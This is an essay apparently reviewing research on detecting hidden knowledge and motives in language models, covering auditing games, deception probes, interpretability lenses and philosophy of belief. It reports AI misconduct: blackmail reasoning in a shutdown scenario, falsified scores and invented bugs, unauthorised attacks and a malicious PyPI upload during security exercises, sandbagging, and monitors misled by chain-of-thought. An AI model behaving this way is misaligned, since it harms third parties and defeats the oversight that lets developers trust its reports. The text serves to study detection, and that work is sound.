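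Later work reports similar findings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven studies in which modest extra training restored knowledge that models had supposedly lost. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that even training on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should call much of the work on unlearning "suppression" and reserve "unlearning" for methods that leave a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data.

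An inspector who relied on questioning alone would have concluded that all this knowledge was missing. Searching the activations might not have found it either. One popular unlearning method scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Deeb and Roger point out that probes then find little, although jailbreaks can still extract the information. Retraining is a stronger test because it changes the weights that were suppressing the knowledge. It works best when the inspector already has some of the missing facts to train on. Even then, a failure to recover the rest could mean that the retraining was too weak.

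### Whether anyone could make a complete inventory

Researchers can test a model for knowledge they think to look for. A company worried about biological weapons can list the relevant facts and test for each one using questioning, prefilling, verbalisers and retraining. The results show the minimum the model knows, since a better method might find more.

Listing everything a model knows by testing one fact at a time would take a huge number of comparisons. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, testing a single fact requires a question and a set of possible answers. They point out that the relation "married to" has about 8.2 billion possible answers, one for each living person. Testing every possible couple would take more than $3 \times 10^{19}$ comparisons for that relation alone. Reading the facts from the weights could avoid most of this work, but nobody has a method for doing this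 across a whole model.

It also isn't clear what the list should include. A model that stores the birth dates of 1,000 people can work out which of any two is older, which adds 499,500 facts that it may never have stored. Leaving these out would shorten the list, but some of the most dangerous knowledge could come from combining stored facts that are harmless on their own. Someone who plants a memory in a model may also be able to hide it from any efficient search, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold.

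The experiments with known secrets leave most of this untested. Cywiński and colleagues' auditors knew what kind of secret they were looking for, and the secrets were simple. The secrets came from a single round of training, and the team suspects that those arising over longer, more varied training would be spread more widely through the network. Deeb and Roger found some evidence that planted knowledge behaves differently. When they made models learn invented birthdays and then unlearn them, the birthdays were harder to recover than facts from the models' original training. The secrets in the censored models weren't artificial, but the researchers still started from a list of subjects they knew the developers had censored.

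Every model tested for secrets in these experiments had one. A verbaliser that invents plausible details could easily produce a false secret for a model that has none.

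## Whether hidden motives can be detected

An inspector can test whether a model knows someone's birthday by asking for it and checking the answer. Motives are harder to test, because a motive is a tendency that shapes what a model does across many situations, and any one action usually has several possible explanations. Suppose an assistant recommends a particular cloud-computing company. It may have judged that company best for the customer, or training may have left it with a tendency to promote the company to everyone. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two possible motives, $a$ is the model's action and $s$ is the situation, then the odds between the motives after the inspector sees the action are

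$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid a, s)}{P(M_2 \mid a, s)} = \frac{P(a \mid s, M_1)}{P(a \mid s, M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

If both motives would lead to the same recommendation, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. To learn anything, the inspector needs a customer for whom the company is clearly a bad choice, or evidence from inside the model.

A hidden motive may be detectable only while it is active. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, when its instructions said that the customer was a business, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The model told both groups that it had no such goal. A probe for false statements, set to wrongly flag about 2% of honest answers, caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free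 ones. The weights were the same in both cases, but the tendency was apparently inactive with free customers, which left the probe little to detect, so an inspector who posed as a free customer would probably have cleared the model.

### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes the best-known search for a hidden motive, which Amodei cited as an early success for interpretability. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks's team trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or advice mentioning bottled water. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases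 it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

Four teams who didn't know about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

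The game can't show how much of this success came from interpretability, because the same three teams had both the weights and the data. The data was a large advantage because it included documents that spelled out the biases, which a team could find by searching for the right term. Sparse autoencoders could help a team work out what to search for. A company auditing its own model would also have the training data, but if a goal had arisen by accident, there might be no document describing it.

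The Jacobian lens later picked up signs of the same objective without the training data. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers applied the lens just as the model began to reply. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the older logit lens showed neither word. But the researchers knew which words to count. Someone who didn't might have overlooked them in a list that also included "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

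### Which tools help an investigator

Auditing games with people are hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate, most of them far less elaborate than Marks's. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a secret aim of making users emotionally attached. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess.

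The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of the user's side | 53.2% |
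| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and the agent read the tested model's responses. None of these tools looks inside the model. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

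Individual cases show why the averages are modest. One model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features for regulation and AI governance, asked the model about them, and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 with automated prefilling. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this, but when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent worked out the behavior from there.

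Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool supplies good evidence but the agent doesn't use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty failed because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger auditor might do better.

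The scoring was generous, because the agent could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed if the tenth was right. Every model also had something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included innocent models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and cleared two that were harmless. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. An audit that judged each model correctly 80% of the time would still get all five right in about a third of such tests. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing.

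### What the Jacobian lens showed

Models can also conceal a motive by behaving well when they think someone is testing them. Anthropic looked for this in a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to switch the model off later that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". As it read about the shutdown, the lens showed "threat" and "survival". The lens had already shown "fake" and "fictional" near the start, before the model had written anything.

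Before any editing, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its chain of thought that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the activations. After this edit, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or about 7%. This is close to the 8% misbehaviour rate that Lindsey's group found after a similar edit to the same model.

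The result is good evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's behaviour, but not that Sonnet 4.5 had a standing plan to blackmail people. In most of the edited runs it still refused, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. The words "leverage" and "blackmail" don't prove intent either, since any careful reader of those emails would notice the opportunity. Editing may also put a model in a state that it would never reach by itself, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real executive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, thinks it's useful to get closer to how a model behaves outside tests, but a bad sign that the model then behaves worse.

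Anthropic also used the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers had trained it on documents about ways to cheat, then rewarded it in coding exercises where cheating worked. When someone asked this model for ordinary code, such as a program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately" as the reply began. On the same prompts, the lens showed almost none of these words in a normal model. Anthropic concluded in its summary that the "malicious goal was evident in the J-space" even when the model wasn't acting on it.

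The lens may have detected an association between coding and the deceptions in the documents rather than a goal. Much of the signal was already there after the model had read the documents, before any training had rewarded it for cheating. The lens also showed nothing on prompts unrelated to code.

The same words can have an innocent cause. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" because the model suspected it was being deceived. An alarm that went off whenever "fraud" appeared would have wrongly flagged the model.

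### Probes for deception

Researchers can train a probe to recognise deception in general, which could avoid the need to interpret lists of words. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using material such as answers to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

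A common measure for probes is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. That chance was between 96% and 99.9%, depending on the test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. But those conversations had nothing to do with deception, so the false-alarm rate could be higher when an honest model discusses lying or insider trading. The researchers didn't consider the probes good enough to be a robust defence.

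Later work found that a probe's performance depends heavily on how researchers build it and what they use it for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* compared 2,000 probes and traced 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The best single probe improved only slightly on the baseline. Choosing a different probe for each kind of deception more than tripled the possible gain, but an inspector would have to know which kind to expect.

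A probe with a high ranking score can also miss many cases. *AgentDecept (2026)* tested probes on agents that falsified things under pressure. The probe's ranking score was 97.9%, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agent that falsified things was a Gemini model, but the probe read the activations of a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of Gemini's transcript. The result therefore shows that a second model can recognise falsification in a transcript, but it gives little evidence about what was happening inside Gemini.

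Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to make probes generalise by training them on much more varied data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, balanced between true statements and "knowing falsehoods", which the model believes to be false. In nearly all of them, the evidence is in the conversation itself. For example, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the model says yes. The researchers then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. With the threshold set at 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a language model that read the agent's actions.

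However, the agents' secret instructions were in their context, where they could affect the activations, and the monitoring language model couldn't see those instructions. A motive that came from training would have no such text in the context. The false-alarm rate also applies to each step, so an honest agent that took about 1,900 steps, which is not unusual in a long security exercise, would set off roughly 19 alarms.

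A harder test used eight models that had learned a hidden goal in training and denied it when asked. The ranking score was above 90% for five, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for one that deliberately underperformed at maths. The score for this last model rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it hadn't believed it had the goal. A much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit the goal with how likely it is to deny it, did about as well across the eight models.

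Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had raised the same problem with belief in *Did you lie?*, which surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held a belief that drove the behaviour. Models without such a belief may have learned only to give certain responses to certain prompts. If a model doesn't believe that it has a goal, its denial isn't a lie, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it. Cooney and colleagues built models with better evidence of belief but found probes ineffective on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested probes on seven of those models and, probably because they used more varied data and more powerful probes, got good results on all except the one that underperformed at maths.

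Even a perfect lie detector would miss some hidden motives, because an assistant can promote a company using only true statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes aren't meant to catch this.

### Motives that nobody planted

The lens has produced some suggestive readings in production models without planted goals. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the change and "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. In another session, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" before any such word appeared in its text. In both cases, the misconduct was already plain from the model's actions, but the lens added evidence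 that the model recognised what it was doing.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which intent was much less clear. In each, a Claude model broke into real systems during a security exercise. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

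Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. After Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it at first maintained that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. By September it had withdrawn that claim and regretted relying "solely on what Claude said it believed".

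Several experiments had cast doubt on the model's account. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, it judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence pointed to a real system. The researchers also replayed the moment when it committed to the upload, adding signs that the network was real. It then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

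Anthropic then looked at the activations. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" were active at slightly more tokens when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6%) than in similar text (8.2%). The natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of the environment as real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. To judge that figure, an inspector would also need to know how often the same descriptions appear when the environment really is simulated.

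The autoencoders also described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this may only be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue. It considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and says it only weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

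Mythos 5 may not have had a hidden aim. When the researchers reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own work followed. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. If so, an inspector looking for a secret goal could search every activation and find only a strong tendency to finish the task.

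The case of Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to interpret. The model attacked a company it had recognised as real, either because it didn't care about harming real people or because it thought the company had agreed to take part. The researchers replayed the incident in situations where the two explanations predict different actions. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model acted against it in about two thirds of replays either way. The rate fell to about 23% when a banner on the company's system said that access was forbidden, and to zero when the operator left a direct note. The model had evidently assumed it had permission, though it conceded that it had none when the researchers asked who had given that permission. They learned this from the model's behaviour, without reading its activations.

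Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions more than its internal tools, because researchers have less experience with the tools. But the chain of thought misled Anthropic in its first report, and it also misled one of the company's automated monitors. That monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

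### From planted goals to real ones

The audits that Anthropic ran before releasing these models gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested the models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so its auditors had no chance to see the behaviour. This doesn't contradict the successful audit by Treutlein and colleagues, which concerned models trying to sabotage Anthropic, whereas Mythos 5 was recklessly carrying out the task it had been given.

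Planted goals, like planted secrets, are probably easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow behaviour changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations. Success doesn't even carry over reliably from one planted goal to another. Averaged across tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An earlier auditing agent from Anthropic found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in a different set of models. None of these figures can be reliably converted into a detection rate for a new model.

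In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which a team of auditors tried to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Talking to the models wasn't enough to identify them. Some methods worked afterwards, once the researchers knew which models were underperforming on purpose, but Taylor and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the same methods would have worked during the game.

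The coding model that learned to cheat is a partial exception, because it went on to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. The lens signal grew stronger when training rewarded cheating and weaker after safety training, as an inspector would hope. But the safety training had fixed the model's behaviour mainly in ordinary conversation, and it still misbehaved when working as a coding agent. An inspector who took the weaker signal to mean the problem was nearly gone would have been wrong.

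## Whether an inner state settles what a mind believes or wants

Anthropic's researchers could work out why Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company because the possible explanations predicted different behaviour in new situations. But two accounts of a model's beliefs and aims might both fit every activation and everything the model would ever do. Some philosophers think there would then be no fact about which account was right. If they are right, someone could understand a model's mechanism completely and still have no single answer to what it believes or wants.

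### Translating a stranger's words

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised the problem in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a linguist who studies an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist would probably write down "rabbit", but the word might mean a part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and a different translation of that phrase can make up for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers ever said or did. He later added that even the whole truth about nature, including facts about the speakers' brains, wouldn't settle the choice between those translations.

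Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs in a 1973 essay, "Radical Interpretation". An interpreter could work out what a stranger's words mean from the stranger's beliefs, or the beliefs from the meanings, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson proposed that the interpreter assume the stranger is right about most things. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this means starting with obvious questions, such as whether it is raining, and leaving harder topics, such as quantum computing, for later.

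Several interpretations may still fit. Davidson thought this could be as harmless as measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, but it matters more when a belief can stand in for a desire. Suppose a model will spend up to 5 units of effort to prevent a data leak, and that it multiplies the probability of a leak, $p$, by how bad it considers one, $v$. Then

$$p \times v = 0.5 \times 10 = 0.1 \times 50 = 5.$$

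The model may think a leak is likely and mind a little, or think it unlikely and mind a lot. Researchers can separate people's beliefs from their desires by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if the leak happens than a dollar if a coin lands heads presumably thinks the leak is more likely than not. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it.

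Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis also gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knows all such facts about a human brain, but that researchers know nearly all of them about a neural network.

### Sentences in the brain

Whether the extra facts help depends on what a belief is. On one view, a belief is a stored item, like a sentence in a file, that a skilled inspector could find and read. Daniel Dennett argued in "Brain Writing and Mind Reading" (1975) that a belief has to fit in with many others. He imagined a surgeon who writes into an only child's brain the sentence that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, the man mentions the brother. Asked for the brother's name,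 he either realises that he has no brother or insists that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett concluded that in either case the surgeon has failed to give him a belief.

In work from 2022 that Chalmers describes, Meng and colleagues tried something similar on a language model. They edited a middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, so the change had spread further than it did in Dennett's patient. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower, so it had only some of the habits that go with the belief.

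Dennett preferred to think of beliefs and desires as patterns in what a system does. He once described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. The program did tend to do this, and an opponent could plan for it, but that thought was not written anywhere in its code. Mythos 5's tendency to press on with its task could likewise exist without a stored goal for an inspector to find.

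If beliefs are items stored in the model, an inspector mainly has to find them and learn how they are encoded. If they are patterns in the model's behavior, the inspector has to know what the model would do in a wide range of situations, and understanding its mechanism is useful because it helps predict that.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers uses ideas from both views in a programme he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is in France. A system can have different attitudes to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or giving it a probability of 80%. A list of active concepts, like the one the Jacobian lens produces, isn't a proposition. Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough without knowing the attitude, because a model that believes there is a war is very different from one that wants there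 to be a war.

The long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would use facts about a network's computation to list the network's attitudes as they change. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes led to which. Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having goals in a loose sense, so the research programme doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

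No log could list everything a mind believes, since anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and such additions are endless. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes active at the time, or letting an inspector search for particular ones. A log of active attitudes would omit most of what the weights store.

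A deeper obstacle is that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an inner state its content. Some theories base content on what the state correlates with, and others on what it makes the system do. Chalmers writes that correlation seems to work for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while theories based on the state's effects often leave its content indeterminate. Combining the two approaches narrows the possible contents, but nobody has proved that it always leaves just one.

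What an inner state is about may also depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. If AI systems are similar, the weights and activations alone don't determine what a model is thinking about. Chalmers would give the interpreter facts about the model's surroundings where possible, and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". Such a description would usually be enough to explain what the model does.

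Current tools can produce only parts of a log of a model's beliefs and goals. Probes for propositions need examples whose truth researchers already know, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. In 2024, Feng and colleagues got somewhat further by using some probes to identify names and countries and another to match them, which produced entries such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method covers only a few kinds of fact in small artificial worlds. Chalmers expects the full programme to take decades.

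### Four conditions for a belief

More modestly, Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a representation inside a language model is enough like a belief for the label to be useful. They set four conditions, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Take a probe that separates true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell built such probes in 2023, and they were impressively accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". But the sentences contained no negations. A coherent set of beliefs should satisfy

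$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1,$$

so a model that is 90% confident that Paris is the capital should be 10% confident that it isn't. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. They had evidently picked up something that accompanied truth in the original sentences and was different from truth.

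Researchers can easily add negations to a probe's training data, but it is harder to rule out other properties that accompany truth. To train a probe, they need facts that nobody seriously disputes, and those facts are also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners. The examples therefore can't establish which of these properties the probe detects, just as pointing at a rabbit can't establish whether a word means the whole rabbit or a part of it. On disputed questions, the true answer may be hard to check or differ from what most Westerners believe, and these are often the questions where an inspector would most like to know what the model thinks.

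Uniformity means that one decoding method works across topics. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. The deception probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on varied data did carry over to new situations, but that alone doesn't show that a model uses what the probes detect.

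To test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, researchers could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably relying on that representation. Most cases are less clear, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. The same true belief can help an honest model inform people or a deceptive one mislead them. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the model wants before they can check what it believes, which is much like the circle that Davidson's interpreter started in.

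Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. They look inside language models because, when they wrote in 2024, the models offered so little behaviour to study. That reason is weaker now that AI agents work for hours and leave long records of what they did.

### Rival explanations of one network

The same difficulty arises without any talk of belief. Consider a tiny network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two neurons:

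$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \max\big(0,\ 2(x_1 + x_2) - 1\big), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe this as logic, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose $h_1$ is on from 1 upwards and $h_2$ is on only at 3. Then $h_1$ detects "at least one", $h_2$ detects "both", and the network computes "at least one and not both". If instead $h_1$ is on only at 2 and $h_2$ is on from 1 upwards, then $h_1$ detects "both" and $h_2$ detects "at least one". This explanation fits every activation in the table equally well.

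An experiment can decide between the two explanations. The researcher gives the network two zeros but sets $h_2$ to 1, its value when one input is 1. In the second explanation, "at least one" is now on and "both" is off, so the output should be 1. The actual output is $3 \times 0 - 2 \times 1 = -2$, which is closer to 0 than to 1, as the first explanation predicts.

Experiments don't always narrow the possible interpretations of a network to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same task and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each performed the whole task, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They then tested two candidate algorithms more strictly, by swapping activations between runs. Both passed perfectly at many different places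 in the network, giving a total of 159 ways to match algorithm to neurons.

Some variety in explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit has different correct descriptions at different levels of detail. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail and the behaviour to explain, so their explanations did conflict, and more than one remained even when they chose the simplest. When they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they do many tasks with the same weights. Nobody has shown that the problem disappears at the scale of language models, and the sparse autoencoders that produced different dictionaries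 from the same activations suggest that it may not.

Researchers often say that a network carries out an algorithm if they can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's, so that changing one has the matching effect on the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

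They also tried this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John at the shop. With a complicated enough translation, the models matched an algorithm for the task on 100% of swaps, including on examples not used to train the translation. The match evidently came from the translation rather than the models.

Researchers can prevent this by restricting translations to linear ones, which came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But that restriction assumes networks store information linearly, and Hewitt's experiments are a reason not to rely on that assumption. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so testing explanations on very different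 inputs should still expose some bad ones.

### Asking the model

When there are two accounts of what people want, asking them which is right is less reliable than it seems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. Language models can also seem to know themselves when they don't. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), one model correctly judged its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is, but later work found that it was relying on clues in the text that anyone could use.

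Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have any better access than that, by planting "thoughts" with known content. To make a vector for a word $w$, Lindsey recorded the activation $h_w$ after the request "Tell me about $w$" and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w'} h_{w'}.$$

Lindsey then told a Claude model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the thought. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The vectors also didn't make it say yes to unrelated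 questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

Others have repeated the experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that also process images.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
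| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | 0% |

The large improvement in Gemma came from removing a direction associated with refusing requests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. But before that training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Training can therefore make self-reports more accurate and also suppress accurate ones, so a denial alone is hard to interpret.

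It is also unclear how much the models understand about what they notice. Qwen3-VL-8B named the concept less often than when researchers merely steered it towards the word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something is wrong without reliably knowing what, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that they may be reacting to an irregularity rather than representing their own state. A version of Qwen trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but the training may have given it a special-purpose detector. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight open models reported real changes to its own computation better than sham ones.

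Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on motives. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model said the word was intentional. It must have consulted those activations as well as its text, but it also took responsibility for a word that Lindsey had written. One could say that Lindsey had given the model an intention if intentions are stored items, but a single injected concept seems far too little to count as one if they are patterns in behaviour.

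None of these experiments could separate a belief from a desire. When a model correctly reports "bread", the report identifies the active concept but not the model's attitude to bread. A more detailed report would be useful evidence, but it would also be more behaviour that needs interpreting.

### Predicting conduct

One reply is that safety doesn't require a final theory of belief. Méloux and colleagues note that someone with practical aims may accept any explanation that predicts what a network does and helps people control it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model will sabotage users' work, but doesn't need to settle whether it would "really" want to. Chalmers also thinks that a system can have several good explanations. He accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its actions more accurately than a description of its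 goals and beliefs, but argues that people need the second kind of description to understand why the system acts and to see what many different actions have in common.

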